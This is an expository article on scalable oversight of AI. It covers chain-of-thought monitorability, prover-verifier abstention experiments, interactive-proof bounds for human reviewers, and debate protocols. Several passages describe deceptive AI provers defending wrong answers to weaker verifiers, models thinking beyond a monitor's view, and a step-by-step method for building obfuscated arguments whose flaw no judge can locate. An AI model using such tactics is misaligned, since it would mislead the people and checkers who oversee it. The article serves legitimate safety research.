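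Researchers have tried stricter tests than checking whether the answers match. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a model to rewrite reasoning so that it supports the original answer and also lets a reader predict what the original model would answer to a related question. In the pneumonia example, the paragraph about shadows could fail this test, because it would lead the doctor to expect the same diagnosis without the label.

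Another approach is to check an explanation by translating it back into what it explains. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) describes a system that explains machine-checkable certificates about software to auditors and compliance officers. A second network reconstructs the certificate from the explanation, and a program checks the result. The system's explanations passed 90.0% of the time. The check also wrongly rejects 3.6% of faithful explanations. It needs a formal certificate to compare with, and a solver's rambling notes are not that exact.

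Showing readers the solver's own notes would not fully fix the problem either. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step of a model's reasoning affected its answer. They had the model continue 50 times from each point and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step's importance is the probability of that answer after the step minus the probability before it. In one geometry problem, two steps that raised the possibility of a mistake looked equally important, but one left the probability unchanged and the other increased it from about 52% to 94%.

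AI judges that read the reasoning were poor at picking out the steps that mattered. Training a judge for the task helped a good deal with reasoning that led to wrong answers, but much less with reasoning that led to correct ones. A translator working from a correct solution may therefore be unable to tell which parts to keep. Sometimes the written reasoning may hardly matter. In 61% of responses from a small Qwen model in its thinking mode, the model's chance of reaching the right answer was above 50% from the first step to the last.

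### What readable scratchpads cost

Current reasoning models already work in two stages. They first think in a scratchpad, or chain of thought, and then write an answer for the user. According to OpenAI, training teaches these models that they won't be punished for anything they think in the scratchpad. The final answer can then be clear even if the scratchpad is messy, much as in Kim and Lee's system. However, a weak verifier may still be unable to check a clear answer.

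Outsiders often cannot compare a model's reasoning with its explanation. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their study because the models' developers released only summaries of the reasoning. Such a summary is itself a translation, and users cannot check it because they cannot see the scratchpad.

When researchers can see a model's scratchpad, it is usually readable even if the model wasn't specially trained to make it so. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a Gemini model rate the scratchpads of five reasoning models on difficult questions that the models had answered correctly. Average scores ranged from 97% to 99.9% for legibility and from 95% to 99% for coverage, meaning that no necessary step was missing. They chose difficult questions because the written reasoning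 on easy ones may be a rationalisation after the fact.

These scores set a low bar for checkability, because a scratchpad with confused reasoning can still get full marks for legibility if a person can follow it. GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7%, yet in the study by Roytburg and colleagues its reasoning was among the least helpful to weaker models. A weaker model may therefore be unable to follow text that a strong model rates as readable.

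Costs appear when developers or users impose a particular language on the scratchpad. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the small loss from the single-language reward showed up in coding, while mathematics scores stayed about level. The loss can be much larger for languages in which the model has had less practice. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, made models think in a requested language by starting the scratchpad with a sentence in it. Across 11 languages, this had the following effects on two models with 32 billion parameters:

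| | Scratchpads in the requested language, competition maths | Accuracy, competition maths | Accuracy, grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled R1 | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

The loss of accuracy was far larger on the competition problems, which suggests that easy problems can hide a legibility tax. Qi and colleagues also trained a smaller model on at most a few hundred examples in languages it handled badly. It then used those languages more often, but its accuracy still suffered. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of whether a model could instead think in any language and have the result translated for the user. A Thai speaker could then read the answer but would have to trust the translation.

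OpenAI's "monitorability tax" is the extra computing at the time of use and the slight loss of capability that a developer accepts by choosing a smaller model that is easier to monitor. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict things about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving the user. A larger model can do more of its thinking in its internal activations, where a monitor reading the scratchpad cannot see it. OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied about a hundredfold, and found that a small model that thinks for longer can roughly match a large one that thinks briefly, while being easier to monitor. It trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning at the scale of its leading models did not noticeably reduce monitorability, so those models had kept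 it without the tax.

Requiring something a machine can check may hurt performance much more than keeping a scratchpad readable. In *The Price of an Explanation* (2026), a model either predicted the answers to 120 tasks directly or had to supply a program that produced them. Direct prediction scored 63.8 with an average of 1.39 model calls per task. Two program-search methods needed 5.16 and 9.9 calls to reach about the same score. With 16.7 calls, direct prediction solved 93 tasks, compared with 68 for the program methods. A translator could close that gap only by finding programs for the other 25 answers, and some correct answers may have no short justification.

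## Withholding answers that a verifier cannot confirm

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested a way to withhold doubtful answers without training a model. They had one existing model question another about its answers and reported only the answers that survived, so almost the only drawback was that fewer answers were accepted.

### One model questions another

The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that non-experts find hard even with web access. In the main experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was the verifier.

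The prover picks an option and supports it with a one-sentence statement, three to five separately checkable subclaims, and a short paragraph of reasoning. The verifier, which sees neither the right answer nor the prover's private reasoning, can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the subclaim it finds weakest. After a challenge, the prover defends that subclaim and may change its answer. The exchange ends when the verifier accepts or rejects the answer, or after 12 verifier turns without a verdict, which counts as a rejection. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepted it and the prover never changed it. Otherwise, the system abstains.

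In one published exchange about a quick test for a retrovirus, the prover chose the option that involves sequencing a DNA copy of the virus's RNA. The verifier objected that modern machines can sequence RNA directly. The prover replied that copying it first was the standard validated method, and the verifier accepted. Neither model looked anything up, so the outcome depended on what the verifier had already learned about laboratory practice.

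### How many correct answers were lost

Sedoc and colleagues publish percentages, from which the number of correct answers withheld can be calculated. In the main run the system reported 152 answers (77%), of which 128 were correct (84.2%). It withheld 46, of which 24 were correct and 22 wrong. The rejection cost was therefore 24 of 152 correct answers, or 16%. The other runs lost more:

| Prover and verifier | Reported | Correct among reported | Correct but withheld | Rejection cost |
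|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 152 | 128 (84.2%) | 24 | 16% |
| Same pair, second run | 108 | 101 (93.5%) | 46 | 31% |
| Same pair, stricter instructions | 129 | 116 (89.9%) | 42 | 27% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 85 | 83 (97.6%) | 71 | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 112 | 109 (97.3%) | 78 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5-pro, up to six attempts | 148 | 144 (97.3%) | 40 | 22% |

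In every run, more than half of the withheld answers were correct. The Gemini and Flash-Lite pair was the most extreme case, withholding 78 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. Gemini was right 94.4% of the time without the verifier, so the verifier raised precision by only three points.

The first two rows use the same models and questions, yet the rejection cost doubles. The difference is too large to be due to chance, so some setting probably changed, and a single figure for this pair would be misleading. In the second run, questioning also lowered Sonnet's accuracy slightly, from 151 correct answers to 147.

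Other verifiers reject correct answers at similar rates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a language model that rejected 16.2% of correct answers to a set of mathematics problems and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. On different test data, a model built to score mathematics rejected 39.2% of correct answers but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones.

Sedoc and colleagues plot the cost in cents per question without stating the amounts, but they give the number of model calls. An exchange with t verifier turns takes 2t calls, half of them to the verifier. The main run averaged about three calls per question, the stricter run about six, and the run with up to six attempts about 29.

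A developer can replace the verifier with eight calls to Sonnet per question. Sedoc and colleagues also asked Sonnet each question eight times and counted an answer as reliable only if all eight samples agreed. Of the 142 answers that met this test, 130 were correct (91.5%), and the rejection cost was 21%. This method beat the stricter verifier on both precision and rejection cost without examining any arguments. The two methods catch different mistakes, though. The stricter verifier withheld 8 of the 12 wrong answers on which all eight samples agreed. Reporting only answers that passed both tests would raise precision to 96.3%, but users would receive just 103 correct answers.

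### Were the withheld answers harder?

The run with stricter instructions has enough published detail to compare the 42 correct answers it withheld with the 116 it reported. Most of the withheld ones were in chemistry, Sonnet's weakest subject:

| Subject | Sonnet's accuracy | Correct answers | Correct but withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 68% | 63 | 26 (41%) |
| Biology | 79% | 15 | 4 (27%) |
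| Physics | 93% | 80 | 12 (15%) |

Sonnet was also less consistent on the questions whose correct answers were withheld. All eight of its separate attempts agreed on 22 of these 42 questions (52%), compared with 103 of the 116 whose correct answers were reported (89%). The questions with withheld answers therefore seem to have been harder, at least for Sonnet.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) found the same pattern by sorting problems into four difficulty levels. Verifiers recognised fewer correct answers as problems became harder, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how well they caught wrong ones. Some verifiers rejected correct answers that differed from their own mistaken solutions. On hard problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections involved such a mistake.

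It is unknown whether the withheld answers needed longer justifications, because Sedoc and colleagues did not measure length and the prover had to begin with three to five subclaims for every question. The Gemini runs suggest that many withheld answers could be defended well enough. With GPT-5.5-pro as the verifier and up to six attempts, the system withheld 40 correct answers instead of 78 and reported only one more wrong answer. The prover was the same, so most of the difference must come from the verifier or the extra attempts.

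### Sending doubtful answers to a better checker

Sedoc and colleagues intended the withheld answers to go to a stronger model or a person, but did not build that stage. This second check could recover correct answers that the first verifier rejects. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) shows that the best policy for combining a quick check with a thorough one uses two thresholds. The system accepts answers that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to the thorough check. In experiments on mathematics and sequential decisions, the paper reports about the same reliability as checking every answer thoroughly, with far fewer resources.

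A developer can also limit in advance how many correct answers a verifier rejects. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) considers scientific searches in which valid solutions are so rare that a verifier could score well by rejecting everything. It proposes capping the share of valid solutions that the verifier may discard, then removing as many invalid ones as possible within that limit before experts review the rest.

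### Questions beyond the verifier's knowledge

On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku's acceptance of an answer was no sign that Sonnet was right. Only 24 of the 158 reported answers were correct (15.2%), compared with 79 of the 355 withheld answers (22%), so the system withheld 77% of its correct answers. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate at all. Even with the more successful GPT and Gemini pair, 110 of the 268 reported answers were wrong.

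Detecting this failure requires knowing which answers are right, because otherwise no one can tell that reported answers are no better than withheld ones. Sedoc and colleagues describe the failure as a warning sign that needs no ground truth, but the same three researchers acknowledge this requirement in their later paper. The acceptance rate doesn't reveal the failure either. Haiku accepted 31% of answers here, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted 43% on GPQA Diamond, and the answers it accepted were almost always correct.

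The method also assumes an honest prover, one that defends the answer it judges best. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption by giving Sonnet the right answer to each GPQA question and telling it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 false defences (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), but the difference could be due to chance.

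Haiku had accepted a larger share of Sonnet's sincere mistakes, 7 of 47 (14.9%). This doesn't mean that lies are easier to catch, because the sincere mistakes were on questions that Sonnet found difficult, while the deceptive tests also included all the easy ones, where a wrong option is easier to refute. Also, nobody had trained the prover to exploit Haiku's weaknesses, the way Kirchner and colleagues trained their sneaky prover.

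### Two kinds of error in human review

Haiku chose its own questions, and nobody knows how likely any of them was to expose a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues adapt mathematical interactive proofs to model a fallible human reviewer. Each question in their model has a known chance of exposing a wrong answer, so they can bound the two possible errors separately.

Suppose a check, when done properly, passes a false claim with probability at most q, and the reviewer does it properly with probability at least c. Then a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), even if it gets through every time the reviewer makes a mistake.

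The reviewer keeps a score that starts at 1. After each passed check, the reviewer divides the score by the upper bound on a false claim's chance of passing that check. The reviewer rejects the claim at the first failure. If the reviewer will tolerate a 5% risk of accepting a false claim, the reviewer accepts the claim only if the score reaches 20. A false claim's score cannot rise on average, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. This holds even if the model is dishonest, however it adapts its answers.

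Confirming a true claim requires an honest model, because an unhelpful one can always get the claim rejected. If the model answers each question adequately with probability at least a, and a and c stay the same across checks, the guaranteed chance that a true claim passes all n checks is (ac)ⁿ instead of cⁿ.

### What counts as a useful question

A question counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it, whatever the model replies. A true claim must always pass if the model answers adequately and the reviewer makes no mistake. Requests for clarification may help the reviewer choose what to examine next, but they take time and don't add to the score.

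Following up on suspicious answers doesn't guarantee any chance of finding an error, so the reviewer also has to ask questions with a known chance of exposing one. Suppose a conference organiser is checking a schedule against 100 requirements. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random with probability 0.2 and otherwise follows a hunch, and carries out 90% of checks correctly. The guaranteed chance of exposing a conflict in one round is 0.9 × 0.2 × 1/100, or 0.18%. Reducing the risk of accepting a faulty schedule to 5% then takes 1,663 passed checks.

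### Four, five or six checks

Zhang and colleagues work through a more favourable case, in which a model multiplies two 20-by-20 tables of numbers, A and B, and claims that the product is C. The reviewer draws a random list t of 20 zeros and ones, multiplies B by t and then A by the result, and compares the answer with C times t. The two always match if C is correct. If C has a wrong entry, changing the corresponding number in t from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so they can match for at most one of those values. Each properly executed check therefore exposes a wrong product at least half the time.

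The reviewer has a fixed amount of effort to divide equally among the checks, and wants at most a 5% risk of accepting a wrong product and at least a 90% chance of accepting a right one. Zhang and colleagues assume that the model answers adequately 99% of the time and that the reviewer executes about 99% of checks properly, a little less when there is less effort for each. Their formulas give these bounds:

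| Checks | Greatest risk of accepting a wrong product | Guaranteed chance of accepting a right one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 86.6% |

Five is the only number of checks that meets both targets. A sixth would nearly halve the risk of accepting a wrong product, but it would also give a correct product another chance to fail and leave less effort for each check.

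Repeating the whole review after a rejection withholds fewer correct answers but accepts more false ones. The 5% limit on accepting a false claim applies to each review, so six reviews of the same false claim could accept it with a probability of up to 30%. Sedoc and colleagues' results show a similar trade-off. In a run with retries, apparently with Sonnet and Haiku, the system withheld 18 correct answers, down from 46 in the second run above, but reported 18 wrong ones, up from 7.

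The reviewer could instead multiply the tables directly. This would expose any error if done correctly, but Zhang and colleagues assume that people are more likely to make mistakes in the longer calculation. Under their assumptions, the risk of accepting a wrong product is 6.2%, which misses the target. If they halve the assumed mental load, the risk falls to 3.4% and direct multiplication meets both targets. The advantage of smaller checks therefore depends on the mental load, which nobody has measured.

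No people took part in either study. Reviewers' average success rate would not be enough to determine c, because the guarantee must hold even against a model that gives accurate answers in a form that makes them hard to check.

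## Physics debates in which nobody could find the flaw

Random checks are a slow way to find one error among many, which is why a schedule with 200 requirements took 598 checks. Debate is meant to be faster. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, a weaker judge decides who won, and each side has a reason to show the judge the other's mistake. This works only if one of them knows where the mistake is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people in which the dishonest side could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say which step was wrong.

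### How debate was meant to expose a lie

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method, basing it on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one example, Alice and Bob advise someone on a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, Bob suggests Bali, and Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison would cover beaches, prices and weather, but the debaters raise only the points they think will decide the matter. If both are strong debaters, this one line of argument is evidence about all the others. Similarly, an amateur can get a good idea of which of two Go professionals is better by watching one game, without understanding the moves.

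Another of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how much a short debate could settle. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are really six. In each round she says how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob challenges the half he knows is wrong:

| Range in dispute | Alice's claims | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 primes in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
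| 9–16 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge only has to add small numbers and notice that 9 is 3 × 3. Forty rounds would be enough for a range of a trillion numbers. Irving and colleagues proved that debate can give the right answer to any problem in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

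They also ran a small experiment with computer players. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, claimed different values for it, and took turns revealing pixels to a judge program. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of digits. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. However, both players could see the whole digit, so the honest one always had the information it needed.

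Irving and colleagues foresaw that debate might impose a legibility tax. A model may need more capacity to argue for an answer than to produce it. If so, a model trained for debate would be weaker than one trained in other ways. One of their replies was that people may not want answers that nobody can explain.

### Debates about icebergs

A team at OpenAI began testing debate with people in the second half of 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that two people who understood the physics well stood in for advanced AI systems. One honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. It later screened its judges, accepting only people who answered all five questions correctly on a critical reasoning test and got at least one easy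 physics question wrong.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. The team looked for questions that, unlike the grade-school problems Kirchner and colleagues used, have no simple, decisive argument for the right answer.

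At first the debaters wrote freely, and even capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably pick the right answer. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject. The team then divided debates into rounds. Each debater made a few short claims and objected to the other's, and the next round dealt with one of the disputed claims. The last round should concern something very narrow, and whoever won it won the whole debate.

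Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but an increase would make the water spill only if the term also includes the air. The debater could switch meanings depending on which step the opponent challenged.

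The team responded by adding cross-examination. With AI debaters, the honest side could question a copy of its opponent saved just after the opponent made an ambiguous statement. Because the copy wouldn't have seen the later arguments, it couldn't tailor its meaning to them. Human debaters imitated this by replaying the debate if an answer surprised the other side.

Another rule let debaters give up a small part of their score to choose which claim to examine next. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes explained that an honest debater can do this repeatedly, because following the mistake to its source wins the debate. A dishonest debater whose opponent has made no mistake loses points and gains nothing. But an honest debater who has to guess where the mistake is may also lose points without finding it.

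### Building an argument that nobody can fault

Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes. On the honest side, Barnes believed that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe and so its water would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the faulty step.

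The right answer had a short justification here, and a judge who compared the two whole arguments might have preferred it. But Barnes and colleagues wanted each debate to be decided by one small claim, because they expected this to work better in subjects the judge doesn't understand. Their rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it, so even a right answer with a short justification could fail to win.

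The prime-counting debate can fail in the same way if Bob can only estimate how many primes lie in a large range. Suppose both debaters know that a range contains 10,000 primes, and Alice claims 10,016. She estimates 5,010 for one half and 4,990 for the other, then adds 8 to each so that her figures add up to her claim. If the estimates could easily be off by more than 8, Bob can't tell which half to challenge. The average excess halves each round, and after ten rounds it is 1/64 of a prime. By the time the range is small enough to count exactly, Alice's figure for it will probably be right.

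Barnes and Christiano describe a general method for building such arguments:

1. Start with the answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the subclaim sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would help to support the answer even if it were false and the opponent let it stand.
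4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
5. Defend each of these two claims in the same way, and keep going.

If the answer is wrong, either the subclaim is false or the subclaim doesn't imply the answer, but neither debater knows which. After enough rounds, the dishonest debater either is defending something true or has collected so many unchallenged false claims that the wrong answer is easy to support.

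The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. The honest debater says that it has factors, and supports this with a test for primes and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that it has none, chooses a number X, and argues that there is no factor below X and no factor above X. The choice of X makes the two claims seem about equally likely to be false. An honest debater who always knew which claim to challenge could keep halving the range and would find a factor after about a thousand rounds.

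The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest side's proof, insisting that it contains a mistake nobody can locate. Both disputes then reduce to single steps that one side calls correct and the other calls probably correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool anyone for long. The honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than factoring the number. Failing to find a mistake is therefore a good reason to believe the proof, but failing to find a factor is no reason to think there isn't one. Judges could also learn to reject arguments of the "nothing below X, nothing above X" kind. Barnes and Christiano worry more about arguments without such an obvious pattern, and point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

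### One false claim among 1,024

Barnes and Christiano also give an example in formal logic that lets us calculate how hard a flaw is to find. Here "A ⇒ F" means "if A, then F", which is false only when A is true and F is false.

Suppose that F is false and the dishonest debater has to defend it. The debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both A and A ⇒ F. Exactly one of these is false. To defend A, the debater picks another such statement, B, and claims B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To defend A ⇒ F, the debater does the same with a statement C. That makes four claims, and only one of them is false:

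| A | B or C | The false claim |
|---|---|---|
| true | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| false | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| false | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

If A, B and C are independent, each of the four claims is equally likely to be the false one. The debater supports A with both B and B ⇒ A, because B ⇒ A is true whenever A is. A true claim therefore always splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true and one false. However many times the debater repeats this, only one claim is false at the end.

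Ten rounds of splitting each claim in two produce 1,024 claims, all but one of them true. A judge who checks 50 at random has a 4.9% chance of finding the false one, and would need to check 973 for a 95% chance. A debate that follows a single path at random ends at the false claim once in 1,024 times. After another ten rounds there are more than a million claims, and the chance of finding the false one with 50 checks is about 1 in 21,000.

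Asking the honest debater for probabilities doesn't help much. The right probability for any one of the 1,024 claims is 99.9%, and the dishonest debater says 100%. A judge who checks one claim will almost always find it true.

### Why an honest argument looks the same

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, arguments like this could be built for every physics question they were studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Every claim in these examples is about physics, and there seemed to be no easier way to find the flaw than to examine each claim.

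Honest arguments can also be long and fail if one step is wrong, so a judge who distrusted every argument of this kind would distrust some honest ones. The researchers began writing out honest arguments for comparison. Some had around 30 claims each when they were less than half complete. Another, about icebergs, had more than 20 claims, and only one of its branches had reached a claim simple enough to judge.

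The debaters also disagreed very little about the simplest claims. The largest difference was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, a requirement Barnes and Christiano call probably unreasonable. These small differences matter in a long argument. If 30 independent claims each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 74%, but it falls to 29% if each has a 96% chance.

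In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is safe to trust and the other says probably contains a mistake. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost certainly correct even if it isn't. Trusting such arguments weakens soundness, while distrusting them means rejecting more honest ones.

A debater whose argument isn't their real reason for believing the answer may still be honest, because an expert's real reasons may be hard to prove to a layperson. In the interview, Barnes gave the example of a physicist who has solved many problems and found that thinking about energy works better than thinking about forces. The physicist can't easily prove this to a judge, and so has to defend the shortcut or make a much longer argument without it. Debate has the same difficulty with other knowledge that comes from patterns in past cases.

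Barnes and Christiano conclude that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in an answer far more often than they can write an argument that supports the same confidence and that a layperson can check step by step in a reasonable time. This is plausible to anyone who has tried to explain a professional judgement to a client, but it is their impression from the debates, and they did not measure either frequency.

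Some complicated answers avoid this problem. Expert concepts may help the honest debater find the flaw in the dishonest argument. Or the honest debater may be able to persuade the judge that anyone who understood the honest argument would have found any flaw in it, so the opponent's failure to name one counts in its favour. The problem arises when neither is possible.

### From arguments of any size to written proofs

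The 2018 result covered all of PSPACE because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find the mistake in an argument of any size. Researchers knew that real debaters would have limits, but hoped that a model with clever ways of thinking could still guide the judge through a small part of an enormous argument. Barnes and Christiano came to think this hope was "overly optimistic". They argue that if the debaters have only a feasible amount of computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in a smaller class called MA.

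MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who is immensely clever but may be lying, gives Arthur a written proof of manageable length. Arthur has ordinary computing power and can use random checks, like the one for the product of two tables, as long as he is very unlikely to reach the wrong verdict. PSPACE allows an argument far too large to write out, provided that debaters can reach the disputed step, while MA requires one short enough to write out and check. The difference is like settling the count of primes up to a trillion in 40 rounds versus having to check a list of them.

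MA still includes every problem whose solution is hard to find but quick to confirm. However, debate adds little for such problems. Barnes and Christiano point out that if there is enough computing power to check all the steps, both debaters can write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker can look for mistakes.

They make an exception for arguments whose conclusions fail only if many of their claims are false. If 100 of the 1,024 claims had to be false before the conclusion failed, 50 random checks would find at least one false claim more than 99% of the time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later designed debate rules that rely on a similar kind of stability in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025).

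The mathematics behind the move to MA is less settled than the 2018 theorem. Barnes told Filan that the proofs had been "a bit of a headache" and that the team wasn't sure it had got everything right. The mathematics is fairly clear when a conclusion needs every part of its argument to be true, but less so when some parts are alternatives.

### Proposed ways out

One reader of *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step, but expected the reasons for suspicion to be hard to defend. A physicist might feel that an approach will make a problem messy, but be able to cite only experience with similar problems. Barnes could imagine finding an argument about mechanics "a bit fishy" because it avoided energy, but would have no idea what a reasonable argument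 looks like in quantum physics. A judge who knows less than the debaters would often have the same difficulty.

Another reader proposed that, before the debate begins, both debaters write out their full arguments in language the judge can follow. Each could then quote the other's contradictions and unsupported statements. The team replied that this is close to how it imagined running debates in practice, but that it works only when the arguments are short enough to write down, which again restricts debate to MA.

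Rohin Shah, in *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* (2021), was unsure whether the problem would matter in practice. Shah thought the techniques researchers use to make AI systems robust might solve it, but admitted being very confused about how the two were related. The team replied by asking for more detail on how such techniques would help. Shah's doubt is reasonable, since a model might not learn to produce obfuscated arguments even if they are possible. But training rewards debaters for winning, so it would tend to reinforce this strategy in a model that came across it.

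### What the debates established

The evidence that people can build these arguments comes from a small set of questions. In August 2020 the team advertised in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* for volunteers to play the dishonest side against its trained honest debaters. The questions were mostly a few of the harder problems from the early sections of *Thinking Physics*, plus a few probability puzzles. Neither of the team's reports gives the share of debates that judges decided correctly, so the results can't be compared with the 90% target.

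The team did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. A reader who asked about this was told that nobody had, but that the team would be glad to see such experiments. Barnes told Filan that the researchers had "eyeballed" a number of the arguments and had not robustly shown that the method works. They had convinced themselves that the limitation was real and moved on, but Barnes didn't think others should necessarily be convinced. The published arguments may therefore contain flaws that a physicist new to them would spot quickly.

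It is also hard to know what debates between people imply about debates between AI systems. People don't usually think in this way, and Barnes expected them to get much better at it with training. If human debaters failed to hide the flaws in their arguments, that would therefore be weak evidence that trained models would fail too. But an honest model might be better than a person at searching a long argument for its mistake.

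Theorists have kept working on the problem despite the thin experimental record, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes it as a major obstacle to earlier research on debate. Barnes hoped that someone would run the missing experiment, which would test whether people can tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones about the same questions.

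## Debate rules that turn away fragile arguments

In the physics debates, judges had to either trust long arguments, some of which hid a flaw, or reject them all, including the honest ones. Theorists have since published three sets of debate rules and proved that, under each set, a dishonest debater can't profit from a flaw that nobody can find. Each set also excludes some correct answers. The 2023 rules require the full justification in writing. The 2025 and 2026 rules require a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small errors in its subclaims. In a fragile argument, a single such error can overturn the conclusion. The papers include no experiments with trained debaters.

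### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, begin with documents such as contracts, where every passage matters. They point out that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Having lawyers read every contract a model drafts during training would be far too expensive. They therefore want rules under which a person reads a small, fixed amount, no matter how long the document is.

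In the simplest version, Alice writes out her entire argument. Wherever a step needs human judgement, she predicts what a person would say. Bob then points to one step he thinks is wrong, and a person judges it. Alice wins if the step is correct.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this work, uses the example of reviewing research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a judgement call, so Alice's argument includes a predicted verdict on every study. If she lets a bad study through, Bob names it, and an expert checks that one verdict.

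Alice can't hide a flaw in this kind of argument, because a person could judge any of its steps and Bob can predict those judgements too. He can work through the argument until he reaches the mistake. The rules are "doubly efficient" because they limit the work of both the judge and the honest debater. The judge answers a fixed number of questions, and the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras extended the result to human judges who don't always give the same answer. They checked the main theorem of that extension with Lean, a program that mechanically checks whether each step of a formal proof follows.

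These rules can handle fragile arguments. Even if a contract has 10,000 clauses that all have to be right, the judge reads only the one that Bob disputes. But Alice can't use a correct answer unless she can write down a complete argument for it that careful people could have checked.

### When nobody can write the text

The post explains why she may be unable to do so, using a model with two oracles, which are sources that answer a question in one step without revealing how. One is human judgement, and the other is the AI's heuristics, the shortcuts it learned in training. The heuristics can answer every question that human judgement can, and some on which human judgement returns only "I don't know". Each answer from the heuristics can be broken down into steps that a person could judge, but the number of steps may be enormous.

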